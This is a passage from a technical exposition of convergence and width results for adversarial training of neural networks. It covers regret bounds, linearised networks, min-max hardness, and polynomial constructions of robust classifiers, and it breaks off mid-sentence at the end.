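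Ties matter much less when the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that the gradient at any worst point is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the loss from below. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a short enough step still brings the weights closer to any weights with a lower loss. In Cevher's example, once W gets near zero, it moves back and forth within a distance η of the minimum.

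Short steps are important to this argument. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies training as a game in which the classifier and the adversary take turns optimising fully against each other's last choice. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium in which the classifier is robust. This does not contradict the convergence theorem of Charles and colleagues for linear models, which covers gradient steps on separable data.

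### Convergence when the attacker's problem is concave

General min-max theory avoids ties by assuming that the attacker's problem has a single, stable solution. Wang and colleagues began with a measure of how close an attack has come to solving it. They call it the first-order stationary condition, and for a perturbed input x̃ under the max norm it is

$$c(\tilde{x})=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\rho}\langle x'-\tilde{x},\,g\rangle=\rho\,\|g\|_1-\langle\tilde{x}-x,\,g\rangle$$

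where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x̃. The number estimates how much more loss the attack could gain if the loss were linear. For example, let ρ = 0.1 and g = (3, −1), and suppose that the attack has moved the input by (0.1, 0.05). Then c = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Moving the second coordinate to −0.1 would bring c to zero if g stayed the same. In general, c = 0 shows only that no small move helps to first order. The attack may have found a minor peak and missed a higher one.

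Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input within each ball, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Each ball then contains exactly one peak. If c is the largest value of the criterion at the points the attack returns, strong concavity implies that each point is within √(c/μ) of the worst point in its ball.

The assumption also removes the jumps in the gradient that Liu and colleagues found. As in the previous section, let A and B limit how fast the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights and the input change. If B also limits how fast the input gradient changes with the weights, the worst point moves at a rate of at most B/μ. The gradient of the worst-case loss then changes at a rate of at most

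$$M=A+\frac{B^2}{\mu}$$

There is no longer a term that survives as two sets of weights come together. With this smoothness, standard methods for nonconvex minimisation apply. Wang and colleagues prove that after T steps, with a suitable learning rate,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_*(W_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2B^2c}{\mu}$$

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradients computed on random batches, and Δ is the gap between the starting worst-case loss and its minimum. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is a floor set by the imprecision of the attack.

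Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, prove a similar bound for an attack that needs less computation. They treat the layers of a network as time steps of a dynamical system, which the learner controls through the weights and the attacker disturbs only at its initial state. Since the perturbation enters at the first layer, the attack can compute the gradient signal from the later layers once, freeze it, and make several updates using the first layer alone. With p full passes through the network and q first-layer updates after each, the bound has one error term that falls geometrically as pq increases and another that grows like (q − 1)², because the frozen signal becomes out of date. For a fixed number of full passes, too many first-layer updates can therefore hurt, which they also find in experiments.

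The concavity assumption is very strong, and it fails for every ReLU network with a convex loss. Within any region where a ReLU network is linear in its input, a convex loss such as cross-entropy is convex in the input, and every ball contains such a region. Even a linear classifier violates the assumption. Seidman and colleagues exclude ReLU because they need smooth activations, but smoothness does not guarantee that the assumption holds. For instance, if all the weights are zero, the loss is flat in the input whatever the activation.

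Both papers justify the assumption by citing *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, in which Sinha and colleagues obtain concavity by changing the attacker's problem. In place of a fixed radius, the attacker pays a price for distance and maximises

$$\mathrm{loss}(f_W(x'),y)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

If the loss curves upwards in the input at a rate of at most C, the attacker's penalised objective is strongly concave whenever the distance penalty κ is larger than C, with constant μ = κ − C. A large κ makes the attacker's problem easy to solve, but it also keeps the perturbations small. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, C can be as large as ‖w‖²/4. When ‖w‖ = 4, setting κ = 5 is enough, but if training doubles the weights, κ has to exceed 16. The fixed perturbation ball has no distance penalty, so this concavity does not carry over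 to it.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorems bound only the gradient of the worst-case loss, and the loss can be high where its gradient is small. For example, if every weight is zero in a two-layer tanh network with no offsets and both layers trained, the output is zero for every input and the gradient with respect to every weight is zero. The worst-case logistic loss is then ln 2, no better than guessing. In ordinary training of a wide network, gradient domination rules out such points near the random start. The general min-max results include no comparable condition, so they cannot explain why the robust training loss gets close to zero.

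The experiments of Wang and colleagues do not follow their bound very closely either. The floor in the bound falls as the attack becomes more precise, which suggests using a precise attack throughout. But when they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using the single-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 produced a more robust network than using PGD from the start. They then designed a schedule that tightens the criterion gradually, which raised a Wide ResNet's robust test accuracy against 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%.

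### Hardness of the general problem

Without concavity, min-max problems are hard even when the goal is only a local solution. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study approximate local equilibria, which are points where neither the player minimising a function nor the player maximising it can improve by more than ε by moving a short distance alone. For smooth functions and short enough distances, these points always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions must exist by an argument that gives no efficient way to find them. It includes computing Nash equilibria, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems.

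They also prove, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the function's values and gradients may need a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when ε and the smoothness of the function are moderate. By contrast, projected gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional only to the smoothness constant divided by ε.

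*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) explains the contrast by the lack of a potential function. In plain minimisation, the loss falls with each sufficiently small step, so the process cannot cycle. When one player descends and the other ascends, generally no such quantity exists. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size η on the earlier function Wv, without limits on v, each round multiplies W² + v² by 1 + η², so they spiral away from the equilibrium at zero.

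The 2020 proof needed coupled constraints, in which the moves open to one player depend on the other's position. Adversarial training has no such coupling, because the perturbation ball does not depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) strengthened the result but kept the coupling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness without it, letting each player move freely in its own cube. Earlier constructions had used the coupling to keep the two players' choices nearly equal. Theirs instead arranges the function so that every solution gives a solution to one of two problems already known to be PPAD-hard, depending on whether the choices come out nearly equal where they should differ.

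This does not rule out successful adversarial training, because finding an equilibrium is different from achieving a low worst-case loss. The all-zero tanh network meets the first-order conditions for an equilibrium with any perturbations, yet it has learned nothing. A min-max problem can also have a solution without having an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example (x − y)², where x and y lie in the unit interval, x minimises the function and y maximises it. For any y, the best choice of x is x = y, but changing y then increases the function, so there is no equilibrium. If x is chosen first, as the network is in adversarial training, its best value is ½, with a worst-case function value of ¼.

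The hardness proofs also concern functions built to encode difficult problems, and nobody has shown that training a wide network from random weights produces such functions. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) presents efficient algorithms for some classes of functions with more structure. In ordinary training, too, finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general, but the kernel argument still works because wide networks near a random start are a very special case.

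Near initialisation, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so for any fixed perturbed input a convex loss is almost convex in the weights. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these losses over the allowed perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss is almost convex in the weights too. This does not make the worst perturbation easier to find, so a proof has to work with whatever perturbed inputs the attack returns.

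## How does treating training as a repeated game prove convergence?

The convergence proofs for adversarial training add up the loss over the whole run and compare the total with what one fixed, robust set of weights would have incurred on the same perturbed inputs. They don't try to show that every step lowers the loss. The method comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions against an opponent who can react to them. Gao and colleagues applied it to adversarial training in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues then made it work for two-layer ReLU networks without changing the training loop.

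### The regret bound

In round t the network has weights $W_t$. The attack inspects them and returns perturbed inputs $\tilde{x}_i(t)$. With those inputs held fixed, every possible set of weights has a loss:

$$L_t(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(\tilde{x}_i(t)),\,y_i\big)$$

The learner incurs the loss $L_t(W_t)$, which equals the attack loss $L_A(W_t)$, and takes the gradient step $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $L_t$ at $W_t$. The attack then determines a new loss. This game is the same training loop as before.

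Now choose fixed weights W* for comparison (the W° of the identity in the first section). The regret against W* is the sum of $L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)$ over all rounds. To bound it, follow the distance from the current weights to W*. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2=\|W_t-W^*\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,\,W_t-W^*\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

If $L_t$ is convex, its graph lies above its tangent plane at $W_t$, so the inner product is at least $L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)$. If $L_t$ is only nearly convex, the inner product may fall short of that by some small amount ξ, the linearisation error. Rearranging gives

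$$L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)\;\le\;\frac{\|W_t-W^*\|^2-\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2+\xi$$

When we add this up over T rounds, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, and dropping the last only weakens the bound. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to W*, and let G be an upper limit on the length of the gradients. Dividing by T gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t L_t(W_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t L_t(W^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\xi$$

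Apart from ξ, this is the textbook analysis of online gradient descent. But the first term on the right still depends on the attack.

The decisive step removes that dependence. The attack chose $\tilde{x}_i(t)$ to hurt $W_t$ and paid no attention to W*. Still, the point lies in the perturbation ball around $x_i$, so the loss of W* there is at most its highest loss anywhere in the ball. Averaging over the examples gives $L_t(W^*)\le L_*(W^*)$ in every round, and therefore

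$$\frac1T\sum_t L_A(W_t)\;\le\;L_*(W^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\xi$$

This argument does not require the attack to be strong, continuous or consistent from round to round. In the previous section's example, a tiny change in the weights moved the attack from a peak of 0.2 to one of 1.0. If W* has a loss of at most 0.01 throughout that ball, its loss is at most 0.01 at both peaks, so the jump does not affect the bound. The bound does not establish whether a robust W* exists near the initial weights, or how far the worst-case loss exceeds the attack loss.

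The expansion also shows that whenever the attack loss exceeds $L_*(W^*)$ by more than ηG²/2 + ξ, the step brings the weights closer to W*. The squared distance to W* starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often and by how much the loss can exceed that threshold. This distance serves as the potential function that general min-max problems lack.

Cevher's example from the previous section, with the loss Wv and W* = 0, illustrates the bound. If training starts at W = 1 with η = 0.1, then D = G = 1. The weight reaches zero after ten steps and then alternates between 0 and −0.1, provided the attack returns v = 1 at every tie. The average loss over the first 100 rounds is 0.1, which equals the bound of 1/(2 · 0.1 · 100) + 0.1/2.

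For a larger problem, suppose that D = 10, G = 1 and the average loss should come within ε = 0.1 of $L_*(W^*)$, ignoring ξ. With η = 0.1, the term ηG²/2 is 0.05. The term D²/(2ηT) is 500/T, which falls to 0.05 when T = 10,000. In general the best choice is η = ε/G², which gives

$$T=\left(\frac{DG}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of steps, whereas under the kernel argument for ordinary training, halving the errors adds only a fixed number.

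### The linearised network

To bound the linearisation error ξ, Zhang and colleagues compare the two-layer ReLU network with a linearised network:

$$\hat f_W(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\langle w_r-w_r(0),\,x\rangle\;\mathbf 1\{\langle w_r(0),x\rangle+b_r\ge 0\}$$

Here $w_r(0)$ is the starting value of $w_r$, and the last factor is 1 if unit r was active on input x at the start and 0 otherwise. The linearised network keeps these 0/1 values fixed as the weights change. For a fixed input, its output is a weighted sum of the changes in the weights, so it is linear in W, and a convex loss of that output is convex in W. The output is still a complicated function of x because different inputs activate different units.

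The real network departs from this approximation when weight movements switch units on or off. Zhang and colleagues bound the effect by counting those units. Suppose each $w_r$ moves by at most R/m^(2/3), where R is a number that does not grow with the width. Under their initialisation, the sum inside a unit starts at a random value of typical size 1/√m. The movement can flip the unit only if that value was within R/m^(2/3) of zero, which has a probability of order R/m^(1/6). So about R·m^(5/6) of the m units can flip. Each has an output weight of ±1/m^(1/3), so flipping it changes the output by at most about R/m. The total error is of order

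$$R\,m^{5/6}\times\frac{R}{m}=\frac{R^2}{m^{1/6}}$$

The linearised network also omits the real network's initial output, which the proof shows is at most of order 1/m^(1/6).

Each of the m units can contribute R/m to the linearised output, so the output can reach a size of R. Extra width slowly removes the error without limiting what the network can represent. Ignoring constants, if R = 10, the error falls to 0.1 only when m^(1/6) = 1,000, which requires 10^18 hidden units.

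The training loop follows the gradient of the real network, while the convexity inequality holds for the linearised one. The two gradients differ only at units that have flipped on some perturbed input. Zhang and colleagues show that so few units flip that the resulting error vanishes as the width grows.

### Covering every input at once

For ordinary training, the linearised network only needs to be accurate at the n training inputs, which are fixed before the random weights are drawn. An attack computes its inputs from the weights, so it could land in a small part of a perturbation ball where the approximation fails. For adversarial training, the approximation therefore has to hold at every permitted input simultaneously.

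For a single input, the approximation fails with some small probability. The probability of a failure anywhere in a finite set is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound). To use this bound, Zhang and colleagues place a fine net of points over the input space, so that every permitted input is within 1/m of some point. In d dimensions this takes about exp(O(d ln m)) points, so the failure probability at each one must be smaller than one over that number.

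The bounds in earlier work were too weak for this, since they gave failure probabilities of the form exp(−poly(log m)). For example, exp(−(ln m)²) offsets exp(d ln m) only when ln m is larger than d, so the width m has to exceed e^d. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 coordinates, so the width would have to be a number with more than 1,300 digits.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the failure probability at a single input is exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. m^(1/3) therefore has to exceed d ln m, which requires a width m only a little above d³. For CIFAR-10, d³ is about 3 × 10^10, before logarithms and constants. This is far wider than any practical network, but the required width grows polynomially with the dimension d.

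The exponent 1/3 comes from the network's output at the start of training. This output is a sum of m terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is of order 1/m^(1/3). The proof allows outputs as large as 1/m^(1/6), which is m^(1/6) standard deviations from zero. The chance of an output at least k standard deviations from zero falls roughly like exp(−k²/2), and setting k = m^(1/6) gives the stated probability. The number of flipped units is even more predictable.

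It remains to cover the gaps between the net points. The real network changes very little when the input moves by 1/m. The linearised network can jump, because its switches depend on the input, but so small a move flips only about √m switches. Each is worth at most about R/m, so the jump is at most of order R/√m. Putting these steps together, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))),

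$$\sup_x\,\big|f_W(x)-\hat f_W(x)\big|\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{m^{1/6}}\right)$$

for all weights W in which each unit lies within R/m^(2/3) of its start. The supremum runs over all inputs of unit length with a fixed last coordinate.

For deep networks, Gao and colleagues had already found another way to handle a continuum of inputs. Suppose a perturbation changes the vector entering the first trained layer from u to u′. If V is that layer's weight matrix, then

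$$\Big(V+\frac{V(u'-u)\,u^\top}{\|u\|^2}\Big)u=Vu'$$

so the layer responds to the perturbed vector exactly as a slightly different layer would respond to the original one. A small movement of the input is thus equivalent to a small extra movement of the weights. Existing bounds for ordinary training cover all small weight movements at a fixed input, so they now also cover a neighbourhood of that input. A net of such neighbourhoods then covers the whole unit sphere.

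### The three convergence theorems

Gao and colleagues proved two convergence theorems and Zhang and colleagues proved a third. In each, a wide enough network reaches, with high probability over the random start,

$$\min_t L_A(W_t)\;\le\;L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon$$

where W* can be any set of weights within a region around the start whose size depends on R. The table gives orders of magnitude. Each theorem measures R in its own way, so the same value of R does not mean quite the same thing in different rows.

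| Theorem | Network | Projection step | Width | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | ReLU, H trained layers | yes | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least d² | R²H²/ε² |
| Gao and colleagues, two-layer | smooth activation | no | R⁴/ε² | R²/ε² at the smallest permitted width |
| Zhang and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | no | polynomial in n, d, R and 1/ε | R²/ε² |

In the theorem for deep networks, training checks after each step whether any layer's weight matrix has moved further than R/√m from its start. If one has, training moves the weights back to the nearest point of the permitted region. This projection keeps the network almost linear. It also fits easily into the derivation because the region is convex and contains W*, so projecting onto it never increases the distance to W*. Adversarial training in practice doesn't include this projection, so the theorem describes a modified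 algorithm.

The bound also grows steeply with depth. With R = 10, ε = 0.1 and ten trained layers, R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ is 10^32. Gao and colleagues point out that greater depth can only worsen their bound, because the analysis uses no property of the architecture other than its width. The theorem therefore cannot explain why people train deep networks rather than shallow ones.

The two-layer theorem drops the projection by assuming a smooth activation, such as a ReLU with a rounded corner. For a fixed input, the network's gradient with respect to the weights then changes at a rate of at most order 1/√m. The linearisation error in round t is therefore at most of order ‖W_t − W*‖²/√m, which stays small as long as ‖W_t − W*‖ does not grow too large.

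The proof then has two cases. If the weights stay within 3R of the start throughout training, the regret bound applies directly. Otherwise they leave that region in some round. The weights started within R of W*, and they are now at least 2R from it. But a step can move the weights away from W* only when the attack loss is already close to $L_*(W^*)$ or below it, so the loss must have met the target in an earlier round.

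Gao and colleagues expect smooth activations to make the projection unnecessary for deep networks too, and conjecture that it is unnecessary even without them, but their paper proves neither claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their method to multi-layer ReLU networks as a natural next step.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the projection differently. Their loss changes no faster than the output, so each hidden unit's gradient has length at most 1/m^(1/3), and the unit's weights can move at most ηT/m^(1/3) in T steps. With the values of η and T in their theorem, this limit is about R²/(ε m^(2/3)). That is R/ε times the distance allowed for W*, or 100 times if R = 10 and ε = 0.1. But the limit still shrinks as m^(−2/3), so a wide enough network stays almost linear without projection.

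The number of steps in their theorem does not depend on the width, which may seem odd, since a wider network has more weights to train. The explanation is in the product DG. If each of the m units lies within R/m^(2/3) of its target, the total distance satisfies

$$D\;\le\;\sqrt m\cdot\frac{R}{m^{2/3}}=\frac{R}{m^{1/6}}$$

and since each unit's gradient is at most 1/m^(1/3),

$$G\;\le\;\sqrt m\cdot\frac{1}{m^{1/3}}=m^{1/6}$$

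The powers of m cancel, leaving DG = R and T = R²/ε². For example, if R = 10 and ε = 0.1, a network with a million hidden units has D = 1, G = 10 and a learning rate ε/G² of 0.001. With 10^12 hidden units, D = 0.1, G = 100 and the learning rate is 0.00001. Both networks need about 10,000 steps, because the wider one has a shorter distance to cover but its steeper gradients require smaller steps.

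### The best round and the last round

These theorems bound the average loss over the run, or the loss in its best round, but not the loss of the final network. An average of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds allows 500 rounds with a loss of 2, and the last round could be one of them. Cevher's small example illustrates this, since its loss never settles.

The gap is easy to close in practice by saving the weights from the best round, since the loop already computes the attack loss in every round. With random batches, that loss is only an estimate. Averaging the weights over all rounds, which is also standard in online learning, is less reliable here. It works if the attack is exact, because the worst-case loss is itself nearly convex in the weights. But a heuristic attack may find points against the averaged network that it never used during training, and the regret bound does not cover those points.

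The regret bound explains why the attack loss is low at some point in training, but not why it falls steadily, as Mądry and colleagues observed. A loss that kept spiking would also be consistent with the bound.

### Cheaper training steps

*A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm* (Gao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reuses the argument to try to make each training step faster. (Despite the shared surname, this is a different group from the one that proved the 2019 theorems.) Normally a step on a two-layer network takes time proportional to mnd, since each of the m units processes n inputs with d coordinates. If most units output zero on a given input, an algorithm that could find the active ones quickly could skip the rest.

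They use a shifted ReLU, which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a positive threshold, and store the hidden weights in a search tree that finds the active units for a given input. They claim that finding these units, running the network forwards and backwards on them, and updating the tree takes roughly m^(1−Θ(1/d))·nd time per step. This is faster than computing every unit by a factor of m^(Θ(1/d)), which is close to 1 for images with thousands of coordinates. An attack such as PGD needs additional passes through the network.

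For convergence, they follow Zhang and colleagues with different powers of m, and state the same kind of regret bound with K²/ε² steps, where K plays the part of R. But the convergence result and the speed result use different thresholds. The convergence theorem takes a threshold of order 1/m, which is tiny next to the typical starting value of about 1/√m inside a unit, so about half the units would be active. The count of active units uses a larger threshold, K/m^(3/5), and gives at most

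$$2m\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{K^2}{4m^{1/5}}\Big)$$

This is a small share of the m units only if K² is well above m^(1/5), but their bound on the linearisation error, of order K²/m^(1/10), is small only if K² is well below m^(1/10). For example, with m = 10^10 and K = 40, fewer than 4% of the units are active, but the error bound is about 160. Convergence and steps that need little computation are therefore safer to treat as separate claims than as properties of one network.

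### From training loss to test loss

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use the regret argument to reach a conclusion about new data. They study two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss and allow noisy labels and overlapping perturbation balls. The lowest possible robust loss may then be well above zero, in which case training cannot bring it to zero. The regret bound still applies because it compares training with W*, however high the loss of W* is.

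They also get a better bound by using a property of the logistic loss. Let s be a constant that scales the network's output. The gradient of the worst-case loss then satisfies

$$\|\nabla L_*(W)\|\;\le\;s\,\min\{1,\,L_*(W)\}$$

As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks with it. This matters because the term ηG²/2 in the earlier bound is a floor that does not go away with more training. When Li and Telgarsky put the new inequality into the expansion of the squared distance, the floor disappears:

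$$\frac1T\sum_t L_*(W_t)\;\le\;\frac{2}{2-\eta s^2}\left[\frac1T\sum_t \hat L_t(W^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}\right]$$

Here $\hat L_t(W^*)$ is the worst-case loss of W* when the network is linearised around $W_t$, and ηs² must be less than 2. If D = 10 and s = 1 as before, η = 1, and W* has negligible loss, the bound is 100/T, which falls to 0.1 after 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

To pass from training data to test data, they bound the difference between the two losses for all linearised networks near the start. Up to logarithmic factors, this difference is of order

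$$\frac{sB\,\big(d+\sqrt{\rho m}\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

where B limits how far the weights may move. When ρ is positive, the bound grows with the width. The linearisation error, on the other hand, shrinks with the width, so m has to grow with n, but more slowly. One schedule that works uses about √n hidden units and n training steps, which means 1,000 hidden units for a million examples. As n increases, the worst-case test loss then converges to the lowest value that any predictor could achieve.

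This network is much narrower, relative to the amount of data, than the training-loss theorems require. Those theorems need a width that grows as a power of n, and Li and Telgarsky have no useful bound on the test loss at such widths. Their bound may be loose, and they cite Mądry and colleagues' finding that extra width improves robust test accuracy. They suggest that width may help a network represent a robust function but make it harder to generalise from a limited sample.

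The proof idealises training in two ways. Training must find the exact worst perturbation in every round, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether a weaker attack such as PGD would be enough. It must also stop once the weights have moved more than twice the distance allowed for W*, then return the weights from the round with the lowest training loss. Stopping early keeps the network almost linear. Early stopping is also used in practice against robust overfitting, but Li and Telgarsky expect theirs to happen long before robust overfitting begins.

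Choosing the right time to stop training requires knowing how far a good W* is from the initial weights. Li and Telgarsky suggest using held-out data to choose the stopping point in practice. In the theory, this distance also determines the required network width, number of steps and amount of data. Their theorem guarantees only that the distance is finite for any given data distribution and target loss.

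## Is there a robustly fitting network near the random start, and how wide must it be?

The regret bound compares training with a fixed set of weights W* near the start, so it is useful only if some such W* has a low worst-case loss. Choosing the starting weights themselves as W* guarantees no improvement over the untrained network. With Zhang and colleagues' initialisation, a very wide network's output starts close to zero. If the labels are ±1 and the loss is the distance between output and label, the worst-case loss of the starting weights is about 1, so the bound guarantees only that the attack loss is at most about 1 in some round.

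A useful guarantee needs weights W* that fit the training data robustly. These weights must also be close to the random start, because their distance from it, measured by R, determines the number of training steps and the required width.

### A robust function in the kernel's function space

Gao and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to look for W*. Every kernel K has a function space, which contains the weighted sums of K(x, x_t) over any points x_t, and the limits of those sums. For the neural tangent kernel, these are roughly the functions that an infinitely wide linearised network can represent. Each function has a norm, which measures how far the weights must move to produce it.

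Their main assumption is that for every ε this space contains a function that stays within ε of the correct label throughout every perturbation ball. The rest of the proof turns this function into a finite network. First they approximate it by a function of the form

$$h(x)=\int \langle c(w),x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,dw$$

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation and c(w) is a vector of coefficients for a hidden unit with weights w. Then they draw M units at random from the Gaussian density $p_0$ and replace the integral with an average, in which unit r has the coefficients $c(w_r)/(M p_0(w_r))$. This technique is known as random features. Let B be the largest value of ‖c(w)‖/p₀(w). With probability at least 1 − p, the average differs from h by at most

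$$\frac{CB}{\sqrt M}\left(2\sqrt d+\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}\right)$$

at every point of the unit sphere, where C bounds σ′ and its rate of change. The random units are the network's hidden units at the start, and the coefficients determine how far their weights have to move. The total distance is at most B/2, which gives the value of R.

For example, take C = 1, B = 10, p = 0.01 and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. An error of 0.1 then requires about 130 million random units, which is large but not absurd. But B may be enormous. Gao and colleagues warn that functions of d variables can have norms exponentially large in d, so their result offers only "qualitative guidance" on whether robust classifiers exist.

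When Gao and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one of the three reviewers objected that they repeatedly claimed to show that networks find robust classifiers, although this depended on an assumption that might not hold. The reviewer asked them to state the assumption in the introduction, and raised the paper's score after they promised to be more open about it.

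Gao and colleagues give a partial answer. Many activations have a universal kernel, whose function space can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. If perturbation balls with different labels do not overlap, a continuous robust function exists, and a universal kernel can approximate it. They apply this argument to the quadratic ReLU, which squares the output of the ordinary ReLU. Its kernel's function space contains only even functions, which give x and −x the same value, so each ball must also not overlap the mirror image of any ball with a different label. Adding a constant coordinate to every input ensures that this extra condition holds.

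The assumption is then unnecessary, but the required width is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on the data and the perturbations. The exponent comes from a gap between average and worst-case error. The result they build on controls only the mean squared error over the sphere, whereas an attack can pick the single worst point. If the error exceeds ε somewhere, it stays above ε/2 in a surrounding region whose radius is proportional to ε, because the functions involved cannot change arbitrarily fast. That region covers a share of the sphere of order ε^(d−1) and adds about ε² · ε^(d−1) to the mean squared error. To exclude such a spike, the mean squared error has to fall below roughly ε^(d+1).

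With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the factor 1/ε^(d+1) is 10^3,073. To place a function in the kernel's space, the proof also requires bounded derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2, which is about 1,538 for CIFAR-10. A function that changes from +1 to −1 across a narrow gap usually has huge derivatives of that order.

### One bump for each training example

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on d by writing down a robust function explicitly. They assume that every input has length 1 and last coordinate 1/2, which extra coordinates can arrange, and that labels lie between −1 and 1. Their function is

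$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,q(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$$

Here q is a polynomial in one variable. Each training example $x_i$ contributes a bump, a term that is close to the example's label near $x_i$ and close to zero near every other example.

For unit vectors, the inner product determines the distance, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩. A perturbed version of $x_i$ lies within ρ of $x_i$, so its inner product with $x_i$ is at least 1 − ρ²/2. If all training inputs are at least δ apart, the same perturbed input is at least δ − ρ from every other $x_j$, and its inner product with $x_j$ is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The polynomial therefore has to be close to 1 above the first threshold and close to 0 below the second. The gap between the thresholds is

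$$\frac{(\delta-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{2}=\frac{\delta(\delta-2\rho)}{2}$$

This gives the separability γ = δ(δ − 2ρ), which leaves a gap of γ/2 in which the polynomial can rise from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the assumption with inputs drawn uniformly from the permitted set. In high dimension such inputs are about √(3/2) ≈ 1.225 apart, and they say ρ is usually at most 0.05 in practice. With these values γ is about 1.38, and q must rise between inner products of 0.310 and 0.999.

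At a perturbed input, n − 1 bumps should contribute nothing, and their errors add up. The proof therefore requires q to be accurate to within ε/(3n), which keeps the total error below ε/3. To build such a polynomial, Zhang and colleagues start from the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Since the sign of z is z/√(z²), a power series in 1 − z² gives

$$\mathrm{sign}(z)=z\left(1+\tfrac12(1-z^2)+\tfrac38(1-z^2)^2+\cdots\right)$$

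Truncating the series gives a polynomial, but the series converges slowly near z = 0, so the polynomial must have degree of order 1/η², up to logarithmic factors, to be accurate for |z| ≥ η.

A known method reduces the degree to order 1/η. It writes each high power as an average of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on that interval. The degree of the polynomial in the average is the distance a random walk ends from its starting point. A walk of s steps rarely ends much more than √s away, so dropping the high degrees costs little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues then shift and rescale the polynomial so that its step falls between the two thresholds, which corresponds to η = γ/8. Their bound on the degree is

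$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\varepsilon}$$

For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.1, D is about 296, whereas stopping the power series directly would need a degree of about 1,000.

### From the polynomial to a ReLU network

Zhang and colleagues first represent f* with the linearised network. Every input's last coordinate is 1/2, so increasing unit r's last weight by v adds $a_r v/2$ to the output on every input that activated the unit at the start. The linearised network can therefore represent any weighted sum of its units' initial on/off states.

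Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang had already shown that such sums can imitate polynomials. For a unit with random Gaussian weights u and offset β, there is a bounded function h for which

$$\mathbb E_{u,\beta}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\langle u,x\rangle+\beta\ge 0\}\;h(\langle x_i,u\rangle,\beta)\Big]\;\approx\;q(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$$

for every unit vector x. The coefficient h depends on the unit's own weights and on $x_i$, but not on x. Its largest size, call it S, grows with the degree of q and the size of its coefficients.

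Zhang and colleagues divide the m hidden units into n groups, one for each training example, and replace the expectation with an average over the m/n units in the group. The earlier work had shown only that the error is small on average over a distribution of inputs. Because an attacker can choose the input, they need a bound that holds for every input. They get it from the same net-of-points argument they use for the linearisation error.

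Each unit has an output weight of only ±1/m^(1/3) and shares its task with m/n others. To produce the required bump, it has to move by an amount of order

$$m^{1/3}\times\frac{S}{m/n}=\frac{nS}{m^{2/3}}$$

so R is about nS. Three errors separate the real network from the labels. The polynomial is off by at most ε/3, the linearised network departs from the polynomial by at most another ε/3, and the real network departs from the linearised one by a term of order R²/m^(1/6), which a large enough width brings below ε/3.

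Together with the regret bound, this gives their main theorem. For any training set with positive separability γ, there is a width

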